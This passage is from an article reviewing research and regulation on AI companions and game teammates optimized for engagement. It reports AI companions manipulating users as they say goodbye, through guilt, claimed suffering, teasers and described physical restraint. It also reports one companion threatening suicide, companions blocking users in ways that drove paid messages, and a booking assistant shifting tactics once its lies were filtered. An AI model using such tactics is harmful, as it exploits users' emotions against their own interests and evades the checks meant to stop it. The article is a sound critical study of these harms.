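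The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion claimed that it would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted that the user would miss out on something, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Across all six apps, the figure is 31%. The audit can't show whether anybody intended these replies. Users create many of the characters on several of the apps, and a language model may have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimization, developers' instructions or something else.

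An experiment tested how manipulative replies to a goodbye affect users. In it, 1,161 American adults each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies modelled on ones found in the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds before leaving | Further messages |
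|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the person's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complains they are leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Claims to need them | 42 | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies to a user's goodbye led to up to 14 times more engagement than plain ones. That figure is for messages, and it is so large because people who got a plain goodbye hardly wrote any. The most effective reply kept people in the chat 82 seconds longer.

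Statistical tests linked the extra messages people sent after a manipulative reply to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. The reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it did not need an established relationship. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. Many answered politely, as they would have with a person.

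This is good evidence that the replies fail the judgement test, since people kept talking while still trying to leave. But participants were paid, said goodbye when instructed to, had no particular reason to leave, and had just been told to wait for Jessie's response. Someone with a bus to catch might respond differently, as might someone who hears the same line every night.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies from an app. The arm-grabbing and needy replies made them much more inclined to stop using it, with average ratings of 74 and 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a plain goodbye. The "one more thing" reply scored only 43, although people recognized it as more manipulative than the plain goodbye. This reply also held people longest, and a company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

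The tactics can also lead directly to payment. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion would block her during arguments, and winning him back took so many more messages than usual that she used up her free daily allowance and had to pay for more. Another woman's companion threatened suicide when she wanted to break up.

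Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns. These patterns exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in ways that benefit the product instead of themselves. The researchers interviewed sixteen people, some of whom they found through their public posts, so the sample can't show how common this is. The interviews also don't establish that the company designed the arguments to sell messages, although it benefited from them either way.

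### What happens over weeks and months

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They altered the internal activity of a language model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". Its behavior ranged from cold and formal to joking, claiming feelings and showing an interest in the person. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation each.

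In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But attachment increased over the month. People's sadness when conversations ended grew, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although much of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. People also came to feel less understood by the AI. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

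Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. The changes were modest, and the researchers scheduled the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that anyone would have spent hours with the friendlier versions. But it does suggest that short tests, such as PUBG Ally's two-week beta, can overstate how much people will like a friendly companion later.

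Relationship-seeking versions scored only 0.2 points higher on helpfulness, which was not a significant difference. Friendliness therefore made the model more appealing without making it more useful.

In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they reported on their relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 62% of the word-game group had continued playing, while 22% of the Replika group had continued chatting.

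The word games were far better at retaining people, and hardly anyone would call a daily crossword manipulative, so habit alone shouldn't be treated as proof of manipulation. The result applies less to heavy users of companion apps, who chose the app themselves, often because they wanted company.

Studies of how much people choose to use chatbots report worse outcomes, but their evidence is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, those who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomized the type of conversation and the use of voice or text, but participants decided how long to talk, and no group went without a chatbot.

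Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of that association.

But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being all at once, so it can't establish which came first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out about similar observational findings that people who are already isolated may be more likely to seek out a companion. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and 108 of those who did had stopped using Character.AI.

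### Manipulative design in games

Games had dark patterns long before they had language models. *Mind the Dark* (2025) summarizes a well-known classification by Zagal and colleagues, which sorts them into three groups:

- Temporal patterns make people play at times that suit the game. *Animal Crossing* and *Pokémon Go* can turn play into an appointment.
- Monetary patterns sell relief from an inconvenience that the designers created. *Clash of Clans* makes players wait for a building to finish and lets them pay to skip the wait.
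- Social patterns use the player's friends. *FarmVille* required neighbours, which pushed players to recruit people they knew.

The website DarkPattern.games ranks mobile games by their dark patterns and has a category for psychological tricks, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps.

A companion could deliver any of these in a friend's voice. It could remind a player that their crops will die overnight, sigh about the long wait for a building, or ask why a friend hasn't been online. *AI Native Games* (2026), a survey of games built around AI models, raises the possibility that a companion character could pressure players to return, and that an in-game economy could make whatever a particular player wants scarce. A teammate's spending prompt might also work better than a shop menu's, because the teammate knows which rifle the player wants and may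 have just saved them in a fight.

These are still predictions, because no published trial appears to have compared a game teammate optimized for engagement with one optimized for help. The results from companion apps may not carry over to games, since a player in a shooter is mostly there for the match and may ignore a teammate's complaints. The effect could also be larger in games, because leaving mid-match lets down a partner in a way that closing a chat window does not.

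A studio could test this by randomly assigning players to versions of the same teammate with different objectives. It could then ask them, perhaps the next morning, whether they were glad they had kept playing. It could also have them read a description of how the teammate's behaviour worked and ask whether they would accept it.

### Games whose content is the relationship

Shenxiang gives two examples of games built around a relationship with an AI character. One is *BSide: Olivia Lin*, from miHoYo, the studio behind *Genshin Impact*. The other is *Whispers from the Star*, by an overseas team set up by miHoYo co-founder Cai Haoyu. Players talk to a character, write letters, confide in her or listen to music together instead of fighting or leveling up.

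The earlier distinction between helping players and keeping them playing longer partly breaks down here, because players came to spend time with the character. A sad scene in which she doesn't want to say goodbye may be good writing, but it is harder to defend if she performs it every time the player tries to log off, or if the player can pay to cheer her up. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) lists escapist roleplay as one type of chatbot addiction, and these games offer much the same activity with higher production values. That is a reason to study them, but not evidence that they harm players. Nobody seems to have published an audit of how either character responds when a player says goodbye.

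Relationship games can also distress players when a studio changes the character or closes the servers, which is mostly not a problem with ordinary teammates. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), which looks at users in China during the introduction of new rules, says that researchers have mostly studied these relationships while the companion was still available.

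### The case for long play

Studios can reasonably reply that people play games because they enjoy spending time on them, so a companion that gives players more enjoyable time serves its purpose. Shenxiang describes AI characters as a way to keep producing new stories from each player's choices after the scripted stories run out. AI characters also let people enjoy team games without having to socialize with strangers.

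In the puzzle example, suppose an extra minute is worth *v* to the player. The full explanation is then worth 10 + 20*v* and the partial one 6 + 60*v*. The partial one is better for the player if *v* is above 0.1, as it might well be for someone who loves puzzles and hates spoilers. A companion that maximizes minutes would choose correctly for this player, but wrongly for one whose *v* is below 0.1, such as someone who has work in the morning.

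Counting minutes is not wrong in itself, but *m* reflects what a minute is worth to the studio, and playing time doesn't reveal *v*. Jessie's users stayed longer without enjoying it more, and people in the four-week trial grew more attached to an AI they found less engaging.

### The rules as of December 2026

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since January 2026, is the most specific law on companion chatbots in the United States. It covers AI systems that respond in an adaptive, human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. New York passed a law earlier in 2025, but its definition also refers to remembering the user and starting conversations unprompted. This makes California's definition slightly broader, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

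Operators of companion chatbots in California must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. They must also publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. For users they know to be minors, they must disclose that the companion is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

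A video game character is exempt from the law if it can only give replies related to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on topics unrelated to the game. A teammate that only follows orders would clearly be exempt. One that consoles an upset player and chats about their day might not be, and the law would then cover it if it also met the definition of a companion chatbot. The exemption is harder to apply to relationship games, because almost any subject could be related to a game about getting to know someone. Even there, a character that can discuss the player's depression loses the exemption. The law does not prohibit training a companion to maximize playing time.

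The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information, including how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. None of these companies is mainly a game studio. Orders of this kind don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

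Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

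De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics match the EU's definition. That conclusion seems premature. The tactics may well impair judgement, but 82 extra seconds of chat is not significant harm. A companion that talked a teenager into spending hundreds of euros would be a much stronger case.

China's rules come closest to regulating engagement itself. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to Shenxiang's summary of the main limits, providers may not aim to replace social contact, induce emotional dependence or control users psychologically. They also may not generate content that flatters users excessively, encourages addiction or damages real relationships.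 After two continuous hours of use, they must remind users of the time.

Providers must also carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Shenxiang thinks affectionate banter and romance keep players interested but risk breaking the rules, while a companion that only gives tactical advice is hard to tell apart from its competitors. The ban also depends on a provider's goals, which are hard to prove. In the puzzle example, a studio could set *m* too high without wanting players to become dependent.

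### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Timed reminders are the easiest rule to enforce, but they don't address the tactics in the audit, which appeared after four pairs of messages. A reminder after two or three hours would come long after most of those goodbyes. None of the trials described here tested whether reminders shorten play or whether players dismiss them.

*AI Native Games* recommends letting players inspect and reset a companion's memory and opt out of sensitive personalization. This could limit manipulation, since a companion can't exploit information it doesn't have. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, though, giving the model access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Control over memory may still be worth having for privacy, and the trial's result may not apply to a game companion that remembers someone's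 spending habits.

There is better evidence for making the companion less eager to be a friend. In the same trial, the versions that avoided relationships produced less attachment and seemed just as helpful. A studio whose players mainly want a competent teammate could therefore tone down the friendship with little downside. Players who want company would lose something they value, so it makes sense to let them choose.

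Of Chen and Hiniker's recommendations, letting people leave has the most direct evidence. Flourish never resisted a goodbye in 200 attempts, which shows that a commercial companion can be built that way. The Jessie experiment in effect tested the recommendation with its control group, who got a plain goodbye and left after an average of 16 seconds.

A studio could script that one reply and forbid the language model to change it. But if the companion were still rewarded for minutes played, it might learn to act earlier, such as by proposing a new expedition just before the player usually stops. The booking assistant changed tactics in a similar way when filtering removed its lies, so a studio would have to check the whole session, not only the farewell.
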